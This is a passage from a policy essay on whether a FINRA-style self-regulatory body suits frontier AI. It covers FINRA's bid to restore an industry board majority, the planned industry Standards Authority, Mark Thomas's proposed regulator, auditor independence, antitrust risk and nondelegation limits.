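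Such labels can hide ties to the industry. The auditor who checked NASD's compliance later criticised it for counting outside directors of brokerage firms as public members. Defining outsiders this loosely weakens any rule about who holds the majority.

### The proposal to reverse the majority

In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority again (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). FINRA filed to amend its by-laws, and the SEC published notice on November 10, with comments due by December 4 (SEC, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*).

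| Board | Size | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| NASD's plan, July 1996 | 9 to 13 | Non-industry majority, including at least two public governors |
| SEC order, August 1996 | Not specified | At least half public and non-industry |
| FINRA in 2026 | 22 to 25 | 10 industry, 11 to 14 public, and the chief executive |
| FINRA's proposal | 13 to 20 | Industry ahead by one or two, plus the chief executive |
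| Thomas's AI regulator | Not specified | Independent governors ahead by two or three |

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) gives the figures for its present board. Under the proposal, the smallest board would have seven industry governors and five public ones, and the largest would have ten industry governors and nine public ones. The public share would fall below half, so FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from that part of the 1996 order. The industry could also gain majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority.

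FINRA's best argument is that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns a market that its members dominate. It also says that professional staff decide whom to prosecute, members take no part in judging cases, and the SEC still supervises it. These protections make it unlikely that an industry board would openly stop a prosecution. But a board can weaken enforcement by cutting the budget or loosening the rules, without intervening in any case, and the committees whose control would change handle both.

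Critics already thought FINRA too close to the industry. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, accuses it of "securities industry appeasement" in *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. PIABA's members earn their living by suing brokers, so they aren't neutral. PIABA also thinks FINRA is reacting to political attacks, including a proposal in the conservative blueprint Project 2025 to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. FINRA (2026) reports that its chairman, Scott Curtis, defended self-regulation at its annual conference in May. Curtis is also chief operating officer of the brokerage company Raymond James Financial, so an industry executive can chair the board even when public governors hold the majority.

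The SEC's decision will matter to AI because the people who want to copy FINRA often cite its public majority as a safeguard.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises the proposal. Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts on the board, federal supervision and funding mostly from the industry.

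The White House was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies had complained about improvised government action. Export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models in June, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. The plan left open what the regulator would test and who would pay for it.

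The plan had stalled by late September. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The fullest account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li Jia), is a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. It attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

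OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, had apparently not launched by early December.

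The planned Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. It would also certify outside auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources to do the testing.

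The Authority's largest gap is its powers of punishment. Stan notes that nobody has explained how it would enforce anything, and none of its reported functions involves licensing or disciplining individual engineers. FINRA can punish a firm because the firm can't lawfully operate without being a member. A developer that disliked a ruling by a voluntary Authority could presumably resign and keep releasing models. Other members might shame it, or big customers might insist on membership, but neither would be as reliable as a legal duty.

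Certifying auditors could do more good, or more harm, than the rest of the plan. The companies' working group has published no rules for it. Good rules would specify what an auditor must know, which financial ties disqualify one and how much access a company must give. METR's investigators got six days at OpenAI on terms that OpenAI set, and a certified auditor with a guaranteed right to the logs could do much better. But companies that certify their own auditors can also refuse to certify a harsh one. METR worried that it might lose future invitations if it wrote a severe report, and an auditor that could lose its certificate would face a worse threat.

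The overlap of people adds to the problem. Li reports that the planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though they hadn't approached everyone on their list. She would bring expertise the Authority needs, but if METR then sought certification, the Authority would be judging its own adviser's organisation.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes using money from outside the industry to write the standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would help with the definition of "safe", where a biased standard could do the most damage. It wouldn't solve another open problem the article lists, the lack of agreed ways to measure danger.

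### How far Thomas's safeguards would help

Mark Thomas anticipates many of these weaknesses in his proposal for an AI regulator. He would make membership compulsory for frontier developers and have a government supervisor approve every rule. If the organisation failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write its own, which would give the companies a reason not to stall. The supervisor could also punish developers directly and punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules.

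He would give independent governors a majority of two or three, with staggered terms of more than four years. His model is FINRA's board of twelve public and ten industry governors. Three months after he wrote, FINRA asked to reverse that balance. To make this safeguard last, Congress would have to put the majority into the statute, so that the organisation couldn't ask a friendly supervisor to remove it.

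Thomas's method of choosing the independent governors also lets the industry block anyone it expects to be tough, because a candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent ones. He intends this to produce people whom both sides respect, but an independent majority chosen partly by the companies may resemble the boards Allensworth watched, where well-meaning members identified with the people they judged.

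Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule will cost some companies more than others. That will sometimes be true, and it is more plausible when only one company is breaking a rule. But Nasdaq's dealers were also rivals, and they punished the ones who competed because they all gained from wide price gaps. Frontier developers could similarly all benefit from a weak test that none of them would fail.

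His funding plan is better protected, because no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. He would charge the companies that supply computing power, within limits fixed by law, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The organisation would need the money to hire good AI engineers, who he estimates cost about $1 million a year each, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

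The supervisor may be the weakest part of Thomas's proposal. He would build it around CAISI, whose director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the administration's politics. Thomas relies on the organisation's own board to resist that influence. A hostile or indifferent administration could still leave the supervisor without a leader or staff, and the companies would then have a regulator that was supervised in name only.

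Compulsory membership, a right to inspect and a supervisor that can act on its own would still make his version far stronger than the planned Authority. The independent majority would add less but would be worth having.

### The antitrust objection

Rules written by a few leading companies can keep out everyone else. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those developers, but others share his concern. Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models weren't expected to face the Authority's first evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later. Critics told The Information that such developers might have little part in writing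 those standards.

Engineers have abused a safety code in this way before. In the 1970s one company dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. One of the company's executives sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler code. He helped arrange an official-looking letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit and had gained nothing.

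Companies may still set safety standards together. Courts generally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so they would probably allow a well-founded test that applied equally to every company. An agreement about when to release models, or how fast to develop them, is legally riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy. If three of those companies agreed through a private body to hold back models that failed a test, they would create much clearer written evidence of an agreement, even if the test was excellent.

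Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law that sets up the regulator. Tying the exception to a supervisor would follow the logic of the dental board case, in which private competitors could exercise the state's power only if a disinterested official could overrule them. Without a supervisor, the companies would be shielded from antitrust law when they coordinate on safety, and no such official could overrule them.

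### The constitutional objection

Adding government power to self-regulation creates a different legal problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't let a private body make binding rules unless the government keeps control of them. The law professor Kevin Frazier accepts that there is a serious case for relying on private experts, since the government has less expertise and moves more slowly than the AI companies. But he warns that audited self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge (abstract in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

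Two recent cases show how the barriers work. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind horse racing's self-regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject its rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

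Thomas addresses much of this by letting the supervisor approve and edit rules and hear appeals. He also wants limits on those edits, such as restricting them to listed subjects and requiring reasons that a court could review, so that a politicised supervisor can't take over. These aims conflict, because courts may require more government control than he would like, and every increase makes the organisation less independent of the president.

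Review before punishment also takes time. A brokerage firm that stays open for a few months during an appeal can harm its customers, but a developer could release a dangerous model in an afternoon, and if people can download it freely, nobody can recall it. A statute could deal with this by requiring developers to pass tests before release and letting the government supervisor order an immediate halt.

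The Authority now planned avoids the nondelegation problem because it would have no government power. Its founders can write rules without anyone's permission, but they would have to rely on one another to obey them. Thomas suggests an intermediate step that needs no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. They would submit their testing guidelines to CAISI, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that didn't comply. Developers that sell a lot to the government would risk losing those sales if they broke the rules, but the others would face little penalty until Congress acted.
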